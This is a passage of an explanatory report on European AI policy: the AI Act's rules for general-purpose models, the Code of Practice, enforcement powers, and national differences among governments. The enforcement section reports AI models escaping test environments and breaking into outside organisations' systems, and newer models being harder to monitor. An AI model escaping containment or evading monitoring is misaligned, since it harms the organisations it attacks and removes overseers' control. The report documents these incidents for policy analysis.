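# European Coordination on AI Development and Safety Policy: Common Positions and Competitive Pressure

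## What is a common European position on AI, and who can adopt one?

A common European position on AI is a stance that several European governments, or the institutions of the European Union (EU), adopt together on how companies should develop, test and release AI. It can be a law, a voluntary code for companies, a summit declaration or a shared budget. Countries outside the EU's 27 member states can also take part. The United Kingdom and Norway join some of these arrangements, though on quite different terms.

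European governments want AI to be safe, and they want a share of the industry that makes it. Most developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are American or Chinese, so much of what Europe wants to govern happens elsewhere. The two aims have gone together from the start. In October 2020, EU leaders asked for ways to raise investment in AI and, in the same conclusions, for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of its AI policy. At their first summit on AI, held in Dublin on 13 November 2026, they heard from two guests, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field now better known for warning about it (Stanciuc 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*).

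The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, uses "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products; "frontier AI" is not a term of EU law. The Act uses "systemic risk" for the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. In *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission says such models could help attackers use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks, escape human control, or distort people's behaviour and beliefs on a large scale.

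Some proposals go beyond making each model safer and call for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. The AI Act does not do this, so a European position on pacing would have to be new. Article 2 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2 Scope*, exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

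### Four forms of common position

The four forms differ in whom they bind and in what it costs to break them.

EU law is the most binding form of common position. The AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine providers of these models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

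The same law binds governments, but they are penalized more slowly. The Commission can sue a state in the EU's Court of Justice for neglecting its duties, but usually only after years of correspondence, so a government can delay for a while with little consequence. Some governments have delayed. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them. A government cannot lawfully leave the AI Act on its own and would have to persuade enough other governments to amend it.

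A voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it. The main example is the 2025 Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. A company that leaves the Code must still meet all the Act's requirements and loses only a ready-made way to show that it does. The Code therefore gets most of its force from the Act. Without such a law, publicity would be the only pressure on companies to follow a code.

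Diplomatic statements are the easiest common positions to adopt and carry the lightest consequences if broken. Leaders can agree on one in an afternoon, and countries outside the EU can join, which is a large part of the attraction. One venue is the European Political Community, which *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) describes as an informal forum for political dialogue dating from 2022. Around 50 leaders, including the British prime minister, attended its Dublin meeting the day before the EU's own, according to *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026). No court or regulator can make a government comply with a statement of this kind, but a government that ignores one faces embarrassment and may lose the goodwill of other signatories.

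Joint spending commits governments through budgets and contracts. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the Dublin meeting that Europe was planning seven AI gigafactories and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). These are very large computing sites for training advanced models, partly funded with public money. A government that leaves such a project after signing forfeits its share and may owe its partners money. A government that leaves before signing loses very little, and the gigafactory plan was stalling on the day von der Leyen described it, as Stanciuc reported. Joint spending is also primarily a position on industry, and becomes one on safety only if the funders attach safety conditions to the money.

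None of these forms automatically produces a common front, which is a common position that governments keep to when dealing with outside states and companies. Governments can share a law and still bargain separately with the US government or an American developer for access, investment or exemptions.

### Who proposes, decides and enforces

The European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, sets direction but does not pass laws. The Commission drafts them. Two bodies then amend and adopt the draft together: the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, in which one minister from each member state sits. (The Council of the EU and the European Council are different bodies, and the similar names confuse many Europeans too.)

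According to the Council of the EU's chronology of the AI Act, the leaders made their request in October 2020, and the Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The Council settled its own position in December 2022, struck a deal with the Parliament after three days of talks in December 2023, and gave final approval in May 2024, 37 months after the proposal. The digital omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amended the Act and postponed some of its duties, went through the same procedure in about seven months, from a proposal in November 2025 to the Council's final vote on 29 June 2026. The omnibus was a far narrower text, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that EU procedure can move quickly when most governments want the same thing.

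The Commission and national authorities divide enforcement between them. *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the legal text, gives the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. A frontier developer therefore deals mainly with one regulator in Brussels for its models. National authorities enforce most of the other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as recruitment or medical devices.

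The AI Board connects the two tracks. Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, it has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Board influences how the rules are applied. For example, the European Commission records that the Board joined it in August 2025 in confirming that the Code of Practice was an adequate way to show compliance. But the Board's role is to advise and coordinate, and it cannot fine a company or overrule the AI Office.

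### The voting rules

How many governments must agree depends on what kind of decision they are taking.

| Decision | Rule among governments | Smallest group that can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An EU law on AI, or a change to one | Qualified majority in the Council (the Parliament must also agree) | Four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, or any 13 states |
| An EU foreign policy position | Unanimity, with narrow exceptions | One state |
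| The EU's long-term budget | Unanimity | One state |
| A summit statement outside EU procedures | None: each government decides whether to sign | Nobody can stop the others, and anyone can stay out |

The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* defines a qualified majority as at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's population, so a law they all oppose cannot reach the 65% mark, but it still passes if no other state opposes it. If Malta also opposes the law, it fails. An abstention counts as a vote against.

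The Commission also has leverage at this stage, because ministers can change its draft without its agreement only if they act unanimously, according to the Council of the EU's *Unanimity*.

Foreign policy and the long-term budget also require unanimity, though abstaining does not block a unanimous decision. Under Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, a government can abstain from a foreign policy decision with a formal declaration. It then need not apply the decision, but must accept that the decision commits the Union and must not work against it. If the states that do this make up at least a third of the membership and at least a third of the population, the decision is not adopted. The same article lets ministers decide some matters by qualified majority, such as how to carry out a decision they have already taken. A government can still stop such a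 vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy", and qualified majority voting does not apply to decisions with military or defence implications.

Because of these rules, the legal framing of a proposal matters a good deal in practice. The EU passed the AI Act as a law for its internal market, treating AI as a product, so no single government had a veto. If the member states had treated frontier AI as a matter of diplomacy, any one of them could have blocked a joint stance, and the result could not have been a law, since Article 31 rules out legislation by that route. Supporters of a stricter European line therefore have reason to write it as product regulation where they can. But much of what they may want, such as a joint negotiating stance toward the United States or China on the pace of development, is hard to fit into that form.

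### The national security exception

Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act accordingly excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public bodies or private contractors.

According to the recital that explains this exclusion, which Mishcon de Reya prints beside the article, the Act covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, and its provider must comply. The Act does not govern an intelligence service's use of that system for national security. If the service later uses a purely military system for ordinary police work, the Act begins to apply.

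This boundary is awkward for frontier AI because security services routinely deal with several of the harms that the Commission lists as systemic risks, especially cyberattacks and weapons. The AI Office can require a developer to assess whether its model helps people break into computer networks, but it cannot make a national intelligence agency share its knowledge of the same model or tell a defence ministry which models to buy. Any common position on those questions needs the consent of every government, even if a majority in the Council supports it.

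### The United Kingdom and Norway

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and has no vote on EU law and no general duty to apply it. The AI Act applies to British companies only as it does to other foreign companies, when they sell in the EU or when customers there use their systems' output. The British government can join the looser forms of common position, and it can join a common front if the EU agrees to include it. At the Dublin meetings, EU leaders agreed that Britain would be one of five countries joining the EU institutions on Europe's team for the Ukraine peace talks, Xinhua reported. The treaties do not prevent a similar arrangement for talks on AI, although the members of such a team would be free to leave it.

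Norway has closer ties to the EU through the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. EU market laws take effect in Norway after the parties add them to the EEA Agreement and Norway puts them into national law. Neither step is complete for the AI Act. Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU legislation, lists the Act as still outside the agreement. According to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), the government had meant its own AI law to take effect in late summer 2026 but now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, depending on negotiations with the EU. Norwegian companies must already follow the Act when they offer AI systems in the EU.

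Teige (2026) points out in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that Norway gets market access in exchange for accepting rules it had no vote on. Norway does have an observer seat on the AI Board, which the United Kingdom lacks.

### Three kinds of competition

Competitive pressure is the incentive to relax or avoid safety commitments for fear of losing investment, customers or technological position to a rival. What a common position can do about this pressure depends greatly on who the rival is.

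European states compete with one another for data centres, research laboratories and company headquarters. There will be seven gigafactories among 27 member states, so most governments will not host one. Because the AI Act is shared law, no member state can attract a frontier developer by offering a weaker version of it. Governments can still compete through subsidies, cheap electricity and fast building permits, and a state that hosts a large developer may well argue for that developer's interests when ministers next vote.

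The Commission has warned that competition to release better models sooner is leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If the AI Office enforces the rules evenly, EU law can ease this pressure within the EU market, because every provider that sells there has the same duties and none gains by skipping them. It does much less about a race to develop models that companies use internally or release elsewhere first.

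Europe as a whole competes with the United States and China, and its own law helps least in this competition because neither government has to follow it. European leaders usually name technological sovereignty as their aim, meaning the ability to use and control essential technology without depending on a foreign government or company. Von der Leyen estimated in Dublin that achieving it would take at least €500 billion of investment, Xinhua reported, which is more than sixteen times the sum she expected for the gigafactories. A government that fears falling behind the United States or China can object to a safety rule even when all 26 of its partners would keep to it, because the vote does not bind those two countries.

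## What has the EU already agreed for the most capable AI models?

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider, meaning a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. EU governments accepted these rules only after a late dispute in 2023. The rules do not require a licence, so a company can release a frontier model in Europe without permission, although some of the Commission's statements in 2026 suggested otherwise.

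### Which models carry systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure directly, so a model is presumed to have them if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

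A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the panel as an advisory body of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should weigh, such as benchmark results, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of business users in the EU.

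A standard approximation gives the computation in the main training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct the error. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

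6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is at 3.6 times the threshold, so its provider would have to notify the Commission. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. Meta reported a similar figure to the example's, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024.

### Why compute is a rough guide to danger

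The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024, but a regulator looking only at its training compute would have placed it in the lower tier. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

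Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers get the same capability from less computation. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability with much less training computation. Models that reason at length before answering get part of their performance from computation during use, which the threshold does not count. A specialised biology model might help with a dangerous task after training on a fraction of 10^25 operations, and it might not count as general-purpose. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also capture more models that are nowhere near the frontier.

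The compute threshold is a reasonable trigger for a closer look because developers know a model's compute use early, usually before there is a finished model to test. The Act also lets the Commission adjust the threshold as technology changes. But the Commission mostly relies on companies to report their compute use. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other organisations complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results.

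### What providers must do

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish the training-data summary. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model carries systemic risk. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still applies to providers wherever they are based.

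Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise from developing the model as well as from selling or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
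- protect the model and the machines it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act does not specify which tests a company must run, how much risk is too much, or how many days "undue delay" allows. The Code of Practice fills in most of these details.

### The Code of Practice

The Code has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, address the duties of all providers. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk and covers a model from planning to use.

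1. The company writes a framework that explains how it will judge and manage systemic risk, and gives it to the AI Office.
2. It identifies the risks to examine. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be.
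4. It compares the result with risk tiers that it defined beforehand, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.
5. It puts safeguards in place. Some limit the model's behaviour or who can use it. Others protect the model's weights, the file of parameters that a thief would want.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. In some cases the full report can follow up to 15 business days later.
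7. After release it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Step 4 is the most exposed to competitive pressure because the company sets the tiers itself. The AI Office can object to a lax framework, but a company that expects a rival to launch soon has a reason to make its tiers lenient, and the Code contains no common numerical limit to prevent this.

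Most leading Western developers signed the whole Code. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but none of the large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing was a small step for some companies. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, it described the Code's frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, an internal safety policy first published nearly two years earlier. The Code thus gave some companies' existing practices a legal purpose, and was a heavier burden for developers without such a policy.

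For companies that have signed the Code, the Commission mainly checks whether they are following it. Meta must show that it meets the same duties by other adequate means, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing gives no immunity, and only compliance with a formal European technical standard would create a legal presumption that a provider has met its duties.

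### Does the Act require approval or independent testing before release?

Companies do not need the EU's approval to release the most capable AI models. Under the Code, a company may launch a model the same day it files its report, even if no one at the AI Office has opened the report. Medicines, by contrast, need authorisation before sale. The AI Act does require an outside body to check some high-risk products before they reach customers, but this requirement does not apply to general-purpose models.

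The Act requires pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in July 2026 that developers of advanced models must evaluate them before placing them on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The developers carry out these evaluations themselves. The EU's own expanded testing capacity, which she announced in the same remarks, should be working by 2027.

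The Code goes further than the Act on outside testing. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company can skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find anyone suitable. So a signatory normally owes some independent testing, while for a company outside the Code the Act's text contains no such duty. (A non-signatory would still have to persuade the Commission that its own tests were good enough.)

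On 14 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said companies have to prove their services are safe for citizens in order to operate in the EU, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. He was speaking to the press two days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower AI development. Although Regnier seemed to demand more than existing rules require, he was probably restating the duty to assess risks and show the evidence when the AI Office requests it. His statement was not a legal order and created no new procedure.

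The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, contains the nearest thing to a veto. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can stop a company from offering a model on the market before any formal case begins, but it must first make a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act. Unlike in a licensing system, a model may go on sale unless the Commission steps in.

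### The AI Office's powers and the timetable

The duties for general-purpose models and the powers to enforce them started a year apart. The digital omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change either date. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, found that the omnibus did not roll back anything that already applied.

| Date | What applies | Change made by the omnibus |
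| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to investigate and fine these providers | None |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Postponed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed by 12 months |

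The transition period for older models has limited effect. A model released before August 2025 is well behind the most capable models by the end of 2026, and any newer model from the same company already has to comply.

The AI Office can start by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the implementing act, the Commission can require access to the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model, and this access can go beyond what the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot monitor the evaluators. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission considers any contract they had with a provider in the preceding 12 months.

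After that, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, take the model off the market, or fine the company. Fines are capped at €15 million, or at 3% of turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. Providers can be fined for obstruction as well as for breaking the substantive rules. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine.

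Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must act within five years of the conduct, but any investigative step restarts that period.

Few staff are available for this work. Before the powers began, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that about 40 people there worked on AI safety. On 31 July the EU presented a new enforcement team of 38, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is roughly four times either figure, though the categories may not match exactly.

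### How the Commission has used its powers so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had sent many questions but had not announced a fine or taken a model off the market.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler says providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the requests covered protection against security threats, access for independent external testers and monitoring after release. The Commission also pressed companies that had failed to publish training-data summaries.

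Several accidents made these questions more urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

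On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly over specific incidents.

The Commission has also acknowledged a missed report. According to Soares, OpenAI models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required. The omission illustrates a weakness of self-reporting, since regulators can hardly follow up an accident that nobody reports.

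In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer breaches. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk writes that the Commission also requested information about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

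Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said publicly that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Timing could complicate any fine for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI disclosed it in July, when the duties already applied but the power to fine providers did not.

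### The dispute over models inside the laboratory

The larger difficulty in these cases is that the accidents happened during testing, and lawyers have argued that the Act's research exemption covers them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company places something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

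The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Article 55 partly supports this reading, because it includes risks from a model's development. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

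The Act's research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. A model that escapes and breaks into a live company's systems is acting in the real world, but does not fit that definition well. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

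The Commission's position therefore looks stronger for a model that a company later sells, because once the model is on the market, the Commission can examine whether the company managed the risks during development. Its position looks weaker for a model that a company never releases, which may not count as a general-purpose model under the Act. However, a recital (an explanatory passage that does not bind by itself) lifts the duties for purely internal use only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A company that runs its commercial service with the help of an unreleased model might fail that test. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

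If the narrow reading is accepted, a company could keep its most capable model for its own use and have very few obligations to the EU, even if the model could break into European networks. Regulators' market powers are also easy to evade in such cases. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators instead specify preventive measures, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem.

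### Military uses and the pace of development

The exclusion for military and national security systems leaves a second gap. A contractor that builds a system exclusively for an army has no Article 55 duties for it, however capable the system is.

The Act also does not limit the pace of AI development. It does not cap how much computing power a company may use or make it wait between generations of models. A training run above 10^25 operations triggers paperwork and tests, and a run a hundred times larger triggers the same ones. The Commission can hold back a particular model, and a signatory of the Code must hold back its own if it finds the risk unacceptable, but the company's rivals do not have to wait in either case. Soares reports that when journalists asked about Amodei's call for slower development, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to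 enforce security safeguards. Amodei's proposal concerned the speed of the whole field, but those safeguards apply to one model at a time.

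## What is left to national governments, and where do they differ?

The AI Office supervises frontier models for the whole EU, but national governments decide where a company can build a data centre and how it gets electricity, which AI their armies and intelligence services use, and what their ministries buy. They also supervise the products that companies build on general-purpose models. Governments use these powers quite differently, and differences between their domestic industries explain only part of this.

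### What states control

National authorities supervise AI systems, meaning finished products, while the AI Office supervises the models inside them. If a company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the AI Office checks whether OpenAI meets its duties for the model, and a national regulator checks the tool. If one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can supervise the product too.

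According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national regulators can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

Security services stay under national control, and they often know more than civilian regulators about what AI can do in a cyberattack. They also use AI for defence. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to the British parliament, reports that two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. An EU government that ran the same exercise on sensitive systems could withhold the results from its partners on national security grounds.

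Public research and procurement are mostly national as well. EU law requires open competition for larger public contracts but gives governments more freedom in defence. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral. Governments could use procurement to improve safety, since a ministry can write tests into a contract that the AI Act doesn't require.

Under EU rules, a government normally needs the Commission's approval before it subsidises a company, except for small sums (up to €300,000 per company over three years) and some categories of aid, such as research. The rules are meant to stop rich states from outbidding poor ones, but Germany can still afford far more than Bulgaria.

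### Competition for data centres

Training and running frontier models takes a lot of electricity, so a quick connection to the grid is often the best thing a government can offer a developer. EU law sets some environmental standards, but national and local authorities grant the permits.

France is in a strong position because its nuclear plants help it produce more power than it uses, with net exports of 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in investment pledges, most of them private, and his government offered developers sites it had already chosen for fast connection. In Spain, Amazon committed €15.7 billion to the region of Aragon in 2024.

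Other countries have restricted where companies can build data centres. In 2022, after a local fight over a planned Meta site in Zeewolde, the Dutch government decided to confine the largest data centres to two areas. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin for several years.

This competition does little direct damage to safety rules, because moving computers from Texas to Aragon does not change a developer's obligations under the AI Act. But it does weaken governments' bargaining position. A government that acted alone in making a subsidy or a power contract conditional on, say, strong protection of model weights against theft might lose the site to a neighbour. Governments would have to agree on such conditions together, and the AI Act does not attach them to subsidies or power contracts.

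### How many states have appointed their authorities?

The AI Act required each member state to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority polices AI products, and a notifying authority approves the organisations that test certain products before sale. Most states missed the deadline.

In September 2025, ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* reported that only seven states had appointed an AI regulator. The delay forced the AI Board to postpone a meeting by five weeks. By 17 June 2026, nine states had named both authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Another twelve had named one or had announcements or bills pending, and six had named none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

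Germany's implementing law has since taken effect, on 29 July 2026, making the federal network regulator the market surveillance authority and contact point (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The draft law also made it the notifying authority. If the final version does too, the count rises to at least ten of 27. Poland may have followed, as the lower house of its parliament passed a bill in June.

Published counts differ partly because they measure different things. The Commission's March 2026 list had eight contact points, three of which still awaited a final national decision. Only five of the eight belonged to the nine states that the Future of Life Institute counted as finished in June. The other four states, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, were missing from the Commission's list. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) describes the same lag in a database of 72 supervisory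 bodies across the EU and its three EEA partners.

Sources disagree on whether Denmark has named a national supervisor. The Future of Life Institute cites a Danish law, in force since August 2025, that names the Agency for Digital Government. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not named one. The newspaper may have meant a supervisor for the transparency rules that had just begun to apply, which the earlier law may not have covered.

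The gaps matter less for frontier models, which the AI Office handles, than for the products people encounter. Rules for most high-risk products start only in December 2027, so the slower states have some time to prepare. But the Act's bans on certain practices already apply, and a person in a state without a regulator has no national authority to complain to.

States also organise supervision differently. Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, and Cabas Arráiz found that about two thirds of countries spread the work this way. Existing regulators know their own sectors, but a company with one product may have to deal with several of them. Uuk writes that governments compared their experience of market surveillance at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November.

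### Eight governments compared

No government publishes a ranking of safety against growth, so the last column of the table below is a judgement based on laws, budgets and public statements. The entries on EU supervisors follow the Future of Life Institute's June overview, with the entry for Germany updated.

| Country | AI industry at home | Testing and supervision | Main policy | Preferred balance |
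| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | Mistral, the EU's leading model developer | INESIA, a testing network of state bodies; supervisors still at the bill stage | Nuclear power and prepared sites for data centres | Industry first, with public research on safety |
| Germany | Manufacturers and business software; few large model developers | Bundesnetzagentur; the federal cybersecurity agency | 2026 implementing law with help for small firms | Light administration, uniform supervision |
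| Netherlands | ASML, which makes machines for chip factories | Draft law names ten sectoral authorities | Supervision by existing regulators; limits on the largest data centres | More cautious about growth than France |
| Italy | Smaller developers | National Cybersecurity Agency and Agency for Digital Italy | Law 132/2025, with up to €1 billion for investment in technology firms | National rules together with industrial funding |
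| Spain | Publicly funded language models; large foreign data centres | AESIA, a dedicated agency created in 2023 | Public models and early supervision | Comfortable with binding rules |
| Poland | Small developers of Polish-language models | New Commission on Development and Safety of AI, in a bill | One body for promotion and supervision | Both aims, in one institution |
| Hungary | No large model developer | A minister supervises; an existing agency handles accreditation | 2025 decree and an advisory AI Council | Catching up |
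| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind; firms that test and certify AI | AI Security Institute | Testing by agreement; stronger cyber defences | Security and growth, with few duties on developers |

Italy was the first EU state to pass a national law implementing the Act, even though two years earlier it had opposed binding rules for the largest models. It gave its main supervisory role to a cybersecurity agency, whereas Germany chose a regulator better known for overseeing telephone and electricity networks. These choices will probably affect what the supervisors notice first.

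Hungary's government talks mostly about falling behind. Prime Minister Péter Magyar said in Dublin on 12 November that the EU lagged markedly in AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Magyar v Dubline* (2026).

The British government has sounded more alarmed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). British law does not yet require this of developers.

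### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

France, Germany and Italy nearly kept binding rules for frontier models out of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules specifically for foundation models, then the usual term for large models that developers adapt to many purposes. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament added such rules to its version in June 2023. By late October, negotiators were close to a compromise with stricter rules for the most powerful models.

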